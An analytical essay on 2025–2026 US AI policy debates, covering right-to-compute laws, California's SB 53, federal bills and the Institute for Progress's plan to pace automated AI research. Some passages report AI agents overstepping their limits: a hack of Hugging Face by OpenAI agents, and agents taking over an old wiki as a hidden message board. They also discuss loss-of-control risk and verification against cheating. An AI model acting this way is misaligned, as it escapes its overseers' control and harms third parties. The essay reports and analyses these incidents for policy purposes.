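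According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), there were three main proposals by 4 December: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The Institute has therefore lost ground in Congress since the moratorium, though none of the three is close to becoming law. Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) expects the next Congress to want heavy regulation but notes that Trump could veto it. He hopes the threat of a veto will force a compromise on lighter rules.

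### The right to compute

The Institute's second campaign is for state right-to-compute laws, which limit the government's power to restrict the ownership or use of computing resources. Montana passed the first one, SB 212, in April 2025. Chilson and Smith, citing Montana's bill, describe a model that allows a restriction on lawful computing only if it is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. American courts apply a similar test to laws that restrict speech because of its content, and those laws usually fail it.

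Barkley and Chinault, who work for the Institute, surveyed the states during the 2026 legislative sessions. Montana still had the only such law. Ohio, South Carolina and New Hampshire had bills, and New Hampshire's House had already killed a constitutional amendment on the subject.

The laws don't change ordinary crimes and civil wrongs, so using AI to steal is still theft. They also allow targeted rules for critical infrastructure. Montana requires a risk management policy when an AI system controls an infrastructure facility, and Ohio's bill would require one for systems like those that run electric grids.

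Barkley and Chinault give the example of a family whose home server is too powerful to run without special approval. They cite no law that requires such approval. Their nearest case is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. They admit that it was meant to cover only the largest developers, but they fear the precedent.

It is unclear how much such a law would restrict AI safety rules. A duty to publish a safety plan may not limit anyone's use of a computer, but a cap on the size of training runs clearly would. The state would have to convince a court that no narrower rule would work, which could be difficult when the danger is new and there is little evidence. For now the practical effect is small, because state laws cannot bind the federal government and few frontier developers work in Montana.

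### Is AI regulation like zoning?

The Abundance Institute doesn't need Klein and Thompson's book for any of this, but the legal scholar Kevin Frazier thinks the book supports a similar conclusion. Frazier, in *From Paralysis to Progress*, wrote while Congress was considering the moratorium, which he called the abundance movement's first high-stakes test. He takes three lessons from the critique of procedure:

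- The people with the most time and money dominate any procedure, and agencies often lack the staff to run it.
- A procedure that works as planned can still defeat its purpose, as when environmental reviews use up money that could have built clean energy.
- Delay and uncertainty stop people from starting projects at all.

He expects the same from AI laws such as Colorado's, which requires extensive reporting, and New York's RAISE Act, which at that point would have required audits. He predicts that small companies would give up, move or sell themselves to bigger ones. He would rather have regulators set measurable outcomes and let companies decide how to meet them, ideally under a federal baseline.

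The analogy is weaker than it looks. When neighbours block an apartment building, everyone knows roughly what effects it would have, such as housing people and adding some traffic and shade. The people who lose most are the future tenants Klein describes, who are absent from the process. With a dangerous AI model, the absent people may be those it would harm. Hugging Face, for example, had no say in how OpenAI tested its agents. The developer is usually the party with the time, money and lawyers to dominate the process, so Frazier's first lesson can also be an argument for a rule.

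The harms are uncertain too, which makes it hard to show that a safety rule prevents anything. Measuring outcomes would not solve this, because nobody can measure how well a company avoids a catastrophe that has never happened. A regulator can check only whether the company took sensible precautions, which requires some procedure.

Frazier's argument is stronger against laws like Colorado's, which targets discrimination by automated systems and covers many small businesses. Discrimination is a familiar harm that older laws already forbid, so it is easier to weigh the extra paperwork against its benefits.

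Frazier separately criticized the RAISE Act, citing badly sized penalties, an overstretched attorney general, vague terms and a shortage of auditors. A reply published by LawAI, a legal research group, says such criticisms aren't exactly wrong but "tip easily into fully general objections". Almost any new law has some vague terms and an understaffed regulator.

### California's SB 53

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025. Its heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 operations. They must:

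- publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk;
- publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model;
- report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the danger is imminent;
- send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

The California Assembly analysis defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or help with a biological weapon. The Hugging Face hack looks like such a cyberattack, but the damage appears to have been far below the threshold.

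Chilson's *More on SB 53*, published in Out of Control, discusses a late version of the bill. He thought it much better than SB 1047 because it did not dictate how companies build models, but still judged that its costs outweighed its benefits. His most convincing objection is that a developer might have to update its report when a stranger modifies its model, perhaps without the developer's knowledge. He said one extra sentence would fix this. He also objected to the revenue threshold, since a model is not safer just because a small company trained it. He is right, but removing the exemption would impose the compliance costs that the Institute warns about elsewhere on small companies.

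Chilson's sharpest criticism was of the whistleblower protections. An employee facing dismissal could claim to have reported a risk and get a court order on weak evidence, blocking the dismissal for months. He wanted to keep the protections but require a clearer link between the report and the dismissal.

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that the law is too weak. ARI says SB 53 has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their promises, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Tightening the whistleblower rules might therefore weaken one of the state's few ways of learning about violations. The fines are also small, at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the full duties cover.

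Semafor's *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* compares SB 53 with the procedures that delayed housing in California. It also reports Anthropic's answer that the bill would formalise what it and other AI companies already did. Anthropic's position is more convincing, because housing procedures let opponents hold up a project for years, while SB 53 gives outsiders no power to stop a release. But if companies already did what the bill requires, the law may not change much, except by making it harder for a company to drop its precautions under competitive pressure.

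Some free-market researchers accept transparency mandates. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls them the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

### Letting states go first

Supporters of state laws mostly agree that a good federal law would be better, but Congress has not passed one. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's Assembly, told Transformer that "the optimal version is one that exists" (*An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*).

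States can also try different rules and copy what works. After the moratorium failed, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that states with dramatically different approaches could create a patchwork. At the time, New York's proposed RAISE Act would have barred the release of some risky models, and a Republican in Michigan was proposing outside audits. New York's governor then rewrote the RAISE Act along the lines of California's SB 53, as Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* reported, and Illinois passed a frontier law in 2026. Frontier models, at least, do not yet face fifty conflicting sets of state rules, and OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* now calls the three states' approaches "harmonized".

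A critic in Lawfare replies that policy experiments tend to become permanent, and that a real experiment would need a hypothesis, data and some form of replication. It is too early to tell whether any of the three laws makes people safer. An expiry date and a required evaluation would address much of this criticism, and would have fewer drawbacks than preventing states from acting.

### After the security incidents of 2026

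On 12 June 2026 the government used its export control powers to stop foreigners from using Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could comply only by disabling them for everyone. Two days later Chilson and Adam Thierer responded in Out of Control's *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*. They accused Anthropic of whipping up panic about frontier models, but they also called the order arbitrary and unexplained. They wrote that Congress should pass a "balanced statutory framework for frontier model safety" with clear standards and civilian control.

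This goes further than the Institute's position of March 2025, when Chilson and Smith wanted rules for uses of AI and as few as possible for models. That position also turned out to have a weakness. Even without a law on frontier models, officials could stop a release, and nobody had told companies what would lead them to do so. ARI (2026) reported that by August the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases on unspecified criteria.

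The Hugging Face hack came a month after the article. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, called it a wake-up call about loss of control in Fortune's *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). The American Action Forum, a market-minded think tank, said that doing nothing now seemed untenable. The legal scholar Kate Klonick was more sceptical, arguing in Lawfare that OpenAI's account doubled as an advertisement because the company attributed the hack to its models' extraordinary ability, when the cause might have been negligence or a badly configured test environment. If she is right, ordinary negligence law may suit the case better than the Institute's critics think, although it would compensate Hugging Face only after the damage.

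Chilson and Thierer did not say what their framework should require of developers, but the bills now in Congress are probably not what they wanted. Schiff's bill would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, the FDA-style system that Chilson's newsletter had warned against.

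## Preparing for automated AI research, and whether to slow it

A rule that requires approval before release, like the one in Schiff's bill, would take effect late, because a company can use a model internally for months before selling it, including to build the next one. IFP has the movement's most detailed plans for what government should do before a model is released. Its first proposal, in August 2025, was to speed up defences without trying to change the pace of AI.

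### The Launch Sequence

In *Preparing for Launch*, the foreword to a collection of project proposals called *The Launch Sequence*, the Institute for Progress (IFP) argues that markets won't supply the benefits of AI or the defences against it fast enough. Companies have little reason to test treatments they cannot patent. A developer pays to prevent misuse of its model, but most of the benefit goes to the public. IFP estimated that safety research made up about 2% of AI papers and received roughly $100 million a year in funding.

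It proposes four principles:

- Use the "jagged frontier": AI gets good at some tasks long before others, so predict where it will advance first and build there.
- Count the cost of stalled progress. IFP thinks many safety proposals do not, and gives the calls for a pause after GPT-4 as an example.
- Redesign scientific institutions. Some researchers wait 20 months for a grant, and the delay will cost more when AI can produce hypotheses quickly.
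- Adapt to uncertainty while trying to reduce it, mainly through better tests of what models can do.

The jagged frontier matters most for security. A model that can find a security flaw in a program is as useful to the program's owner as to an attacker, so faster defence may be enough for software. But a new biological virus could spread before anyone had made and distributed a vaccine, so for parts of biology IFP would also restrict access, for example by having DNA synthesis companies screen their orders.

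Two of the projects deal with software. Herbie Bradley and Girish Sastry proposed one of them, the Great Refactor, in which AI would translate hundreds of millions of lines of open-source code into Rust, a newer language, before 2030. Much of the open-source code that critical systems rely on is in older languages such as C, which let a program write past the end of the memory set aside for it. An attacker can exploit that mistake to take over the machine. Rust prevents this, mostly by checking each write as the program runs and halting it if the write would go out of bounds. Translation would therefore remove whole classes of flaw without anyone having to find each one. Mistakes in a program's logic would remain, and a translated version that behaved slightly differently could break other software that depends on it.

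Miles Brundage's Operation Patchlight would instead repair the code in its existing language. AI would search open-source software for flaws and write fixes before attackers found the flaws. The three-year national effort would coordinate AI companies and the people who maintain the code, and give security tools and free computing power to those who defend critical infrastructure.

A year later the Institute for Progress (IFP) still described both as proposals, but AI companies had begun similar work. IFP calls Patchlight a more ambitious version of Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak. It thinks there is little time to do the work. In August 2026 it estimated that Chinese organisations would be able to use a model with Claude Mythos's capabilities by the end of the year, and most of a three-year effort would come after that. The Great Refactor would also have to persuade the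 maintainers of many separate libraries to accept the translated versions.

### The letter and IFP's reply

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *The Launch Sequence* had avoided asking for this. Automated AI development means AI systems doing the research and engineering that produce better AI systems, and pacing it means deliberately limiting its speed.

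IFP replied on 6 August with *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026). Fist, Khan and colleagues identified three claims in the letter, noted that it gave no specific justification for any of them, and looked for evidence themselves.

They think the evidence supports rapid progress towards full automation, but not any particular date. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants a "true automated researcher" by March 2028, but a company's ambition is weak evidence, and measurements of engineering skill are better. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks their "time horizon", the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. IFP used METR's January figure, a doubling roughly every seven months, which would mean slightly more than tripling in a year.

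The evidence on "research taste", the ability to choose which experiments are worth running, is thinner. Fist and colleagues report that in one Anthropic study of an open problem in AI safety, the company's models improved performance by 97% and two human researchers improved it by 23%, in five to seven days. Two people are a very small sample, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result because it sells the models.

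IFP also cites a simple METR forecast from February that AI will do over 99% of AI R&D tasks by 2032, about four years after Altman's target date. The forecast depends on present trends continuing.

It is less clear that automation is speeding up AI progress overall. Anthropic's benchmarking puts its Mythos models on a steeper trend, but the research group Epoch AI had found no recent speed-up by August. Even full automation might just maintain the current pace if companies lack the chips to run more experiments or each discovery is harder than the last.

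Fist and colleagues are more cautious about the letter's claim that automation would be dangerous. They call the risks plausible but hard to evaluate, and describe three. AI could help attackers in areas such as biology faster than anyone can prepare defences. Companies could lose control of models that improve faster than the systems for monitoring them. And a company could gain a great deal of power by keeping its best models to itself. Loss of control has the best evidence. After the Hugging Face hack, Anthropic checked its own records and found three similar incidents. IFP supports the concern about concentrated power with historical cases, including the Dutch East India Company's violent nutmeg monopoly and the tobacco companies' deceptions. Those cases show that powerful companies can abuse their power, but not that better AI would give one company that much.

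IFP says that whether pacing automated AI research is a good idea depends on how it is done, and proposes its own version. Government would identify the automated research most likely to cause severe harm and set thresholds for it. If a company crossed a threshold, government would encourage it to move chips and staff from that research to serving customers, building applications, or making further automation safer. Under this plan, AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

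This makes pacing easier for the abundance movement to accept, because the public would get more use out of existing AI. It might also slow research less than it appears to, because a company that serves more customers earns more money, which it can later spend on more chips for research.

### What IFP recommends

IFP calls its 23 recommendations "low-regret": the country should be glad it adopted them even if automated AI R&D never becomes dangerous. The Institute for Progress looked for policies that target only serious and irreversible harms, do little to slow the spread of existing AI and are worth their cost in any case. They should not put cautious companies or countries at a disadvantage, or create a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse. The recommendations fall into seven groups:

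- transparency about automated AI R&D (two);
- government expertise (three);
- guidelines for managing the risks (one);
- verification technology (six);
- resilience to cyberattacks and biological threats (two);
- extending the American lead over China (seven);
- international cooperation (two).

The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants companies to disclose voluntarily how much of their research is done by AI, how they divide their chips between research and customers, and how far their internal models are ahead of the ones they sell. It wants Congress to require companies to publish how they manage the risks of automated research and how they intend their models to behave, and to report serious incidents. It also wants Congress to give whistleblowers more protection. IFP says neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face hack.

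Another incident suggests that voluntary disclosure is too slow. OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. Moody (2026) writes in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* that the company seems to have known about this for many months before it became public. Incident reports would be useful whether or not AI ever automates research, so they deserve the "low-regret" label. The voluntary disclosures would also take little effort, but the companies with the most to hide are the least likely to make them.

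The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests frontier models, would get at least $84 million a year. IFP had earlier proposed the same sum and a staff of 184. The funding is easy to defend because it is about a thousandth of what Microsoft spent on AI in 2025. CAISI would stay in the Commerce Department, but it could place staff inside AI companies and take its findings directly to a senior official in the White House or the cabinet.

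That role carries more risk than the budget. CAISI would advise on export controls for AI models, which officials used in June to stop foreigners from using Anthropic's models. Expert advice might have prevented such a blunt order, but it might also make officials more willing to issue others.

CAISI would write guidelines for when AI begins to improve extremely fast, including the thresholds that the Institute for Progress's version of pacing depends on. The institute gives examples of thresholds without endorsing any, such as a model improving faster than a set rate, or an AI system designing and making an effective biological weapon cheaply with equipment anyone can buy. If a threshold were crossed, the government and the company would consider moving resources, but nobody would have to commit to this in advance.

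Guidelines are easy to write, but a badly chosen threshold could still do harm. If it is too low, politicians have an excuse to intervene when nothing is wrong, and if it is too high, companies can present everything below it as safe. Both mistakes are more likely because Anthropic and Epoch AI already get different answers when they measure whether progress has sped up.

### Checking that others have slowed down

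The Institute for Progress (IFP) argues that American companies that slowed down alone could fall behind Chinese ones, and that neither country would trust the other's promise to slow down. Verification technology would let rivals check what each other's chips are doing. Governments that wanted an agreement today would probably need large-scale inspections or data centre shutdowns. IFP warns that without better tools, pacing "could become a euphemism for pausing".

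It describes four methods, none of them mature:

- Meters on a data centre record how much power it draws. Training a model tends to produce large, coordinated peaks, while serving customers uses less power, more evenly.
- Secure hardware in the chips reports facts about the code they run.
- An automatic system reruns a small random share of the work to see whether the results match, much as a tax office audits a few returns.
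- A trusted AI system inspects confidential records, answers only whether the company broke the agreement, and then wipes its memory.

By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on this. IFP wants a consortium of government and industry to pay for research, provide test hardware and build a pilot data centre. It also proposes a contest in which teams run real AI work on small clusters under mock agreements. Teams would win prizes for cheating without being caught, or for proving that another team had cheated.

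The research would cost little next to the industry's spending, and it could help companies prove that they had kept dangerous biological data out of training. But IFP admits that it may be impossible to verify that a company is using a kind of training only to make its models safer, which matters for IFP's own plan. A meter might show that chips have moved from training to serving customers, but it could not distinguish safety research from research that makes a model more powerful. The easiest agreement to check would therefore be a cruder one that limited both kinds of research.

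The two recommendations on resilience have the strongest case for being low-regret. They include Patchlight, the Great Refactor and $80 million a year for a system to detect new pathogens early, all of which would be useful even if AI progress stopped tomorrow.

The Institute for Progress (IFP) argues that a longer American lead in AI, mostly from tighter chip controls, would give American companies time to be careful and give the government leverage in negotiations. But it might also convince China that talk of pacing AI research is a way to keep it behind, which would hurt the joint guidelines that IFP wants the two countries to write.

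This group also includes a proposal to address local opposition to data centres, which 14 states were considering pausing. Communities could opt in to special industrial zones, and developers would negotiate enforceable benefits with them, such as payments or school funding, in return for faster permits. This would give residents more say than the emergency powers in IFP's Special Compute Zones.

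### If a company crosses a threshold

Suppose the guidelines tell companies to consider slowing down if their models' time horizon doubles in a month, seven times as fast as the trend METR reported in January. Suppose also that a company's internal tests show this has just happened.

Today the company's researchers and managers would find out first, and they would not have to tell CAISI. Nobody has been hurt, so SB 53's deadlines for reporting incidents probably would not apply. California might learn of it from the company's next summary of internal risks, which is normally due every three months. If the time horizon kept doubling every month, it would have grown eightfold by then. A worried employee could speak up sooner, but SB 53 protects employees only if they reasonably believe there is a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law.

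Under the Institute for Progress's plan, CAISI staff inside the company might know the same week and tell a senior official. The AI Incident Reporting Act, one of the bills the institute cites, would also require a report if an internal model had shown, unprompted, that it could materially speed up AI research. The public might still hear nothing, because such reports would go to the government.

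The company would then have to decide how to respond. If it had 100,000 chips and used 60,000 of them for research, it could move 20,000 of those to serving customers and 10,000 to safety research, and leave the other 30,000 as they were. Customers would get faster or cheaper AI. But the company would fall behind any rival that had not crossed the threshold, or had not admitted it, and the guidelines could not force it to act. It would probably slow down only if its rivals did the same. Rivals might be able to verify that the 20,000 chips were now serving customers, but they would have to trust the company about the 10,000 moved to safety research.

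### The argument in September

In early September Jacob Coxon, a senior Anthropic employee, resigned because he thought that an AI able to improve itself had a real chance of causing human extinction. Thompson reported that dozens of politicians in the United States and abroad called for new safety rules. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) observes that the views of the risk that reached the public were some of the most extreme, mainly because "fear sells".

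In *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I.*, the columnist Matthew Yglesias (2026), who has long argued for building more housing, offers a more sympathetic explanation. He argues that most people assume anyone who really thought AI was dangerous would stop building it, so they had dismissed AI executives' warnings as marketing or a bid for favourable regulation. Coxon behaved as they expected a frightened person to behave. Yglesias wants to prevent "a reckless sprint to recursive self-improvement". He asks sceptics to explain why they doubt the danger instead of pointing out that the people who first worried about it are eccentric.

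Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic intend to reduce human oversight. They are trying to hand as much research as possible to AI over the next two years, and people would eventually do little more than read the results. Piper wants government to regulate both companies.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further, introducing a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, told governments not to wait for another warning shot. Unlike IFP's pacing, a ban rules out a kind of AI altogether, however slowly and carefully companies approach it. It would also give up whatever cures and inventions such a system could produce, a loss that safety advocates had neglected, according to *The Launch Sequence*.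 Supporters of a ban can reply that people may not get a second chance after losing control of a superintelligence.

Pethokoukis, the economics writer at the American Enterprise Institute who made the charge of "techno-panic", had such bans in mind. He had seen the mood changing before Coxon resigned. In *FP! Week In Review #43*, Pethokoukis (2026) said he had been deeply sceptical that government would do much to delay AI, for reasons including political polarisation, competition with China and the size of the benefits. But he now thought fear of self-improving AI might lead to a slowdown.

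His other complaint is about who would be in charge. The subtitle of *AI frontier models as America's new frontier* (Pethokoukis, 2026) accuses the AI safety establishment of "already printing the permission slips". This is a serious objection when applied to IFP's plan, because staff inside the companies, published thresholds and a registry of chips would together give a future government most of what it needs to license AI research, even if each is reasonable on its own. IFP can answer that officials stopped Anthropic's models in June without any of these things, so a lack of information did not restrain them. That is a good defence of incident reports and a better-informed CAISI, but a weaker one of verification technology, which would let officials enforce limits that they cannot enforce now.

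Pethokoukis also raises a problem for IFP's argument that preparing now would help prevent a political backlash, such as a broad ban on data centres. He writes that ordinary Americans dislike a data centre outside town mainly because it uses too much power, land and water. If he is right, careful rules for AI research would do little to calm them, and IFP's guaranteed benefits for host communities would matter more.

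People who want a slowdown have the opposite objection, that preparation alone will come too late because companies could cross a threshold before anyone can respond. Altman's target date, March 2028, is about fifteen months away. IFP says AI's hacking abilities are doubling roughly every five months, and at that rate they would grow about eightfold by then. In that time IFP would need Congress to pass laws, CAISI to hire experts and write guidelines, a tiny research field to produce devices that work against determined cheats, and China to agree to use them.

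The Institute for Progress (IFP) does not need all of this to be ready before anyone slows down. It says the United States may already be able to enforce limits on its own companies by threatening legal action, and that the problem is that this could give China an advantage. It puts the American lead at about eight months and says the reason to lengthen it is to gain time to manage the risks. By that reasoning, the country could use a month or two of that lead now for safety research if the danger looked serious enough. IFP does not propose this, and its thresholds are still only examples.
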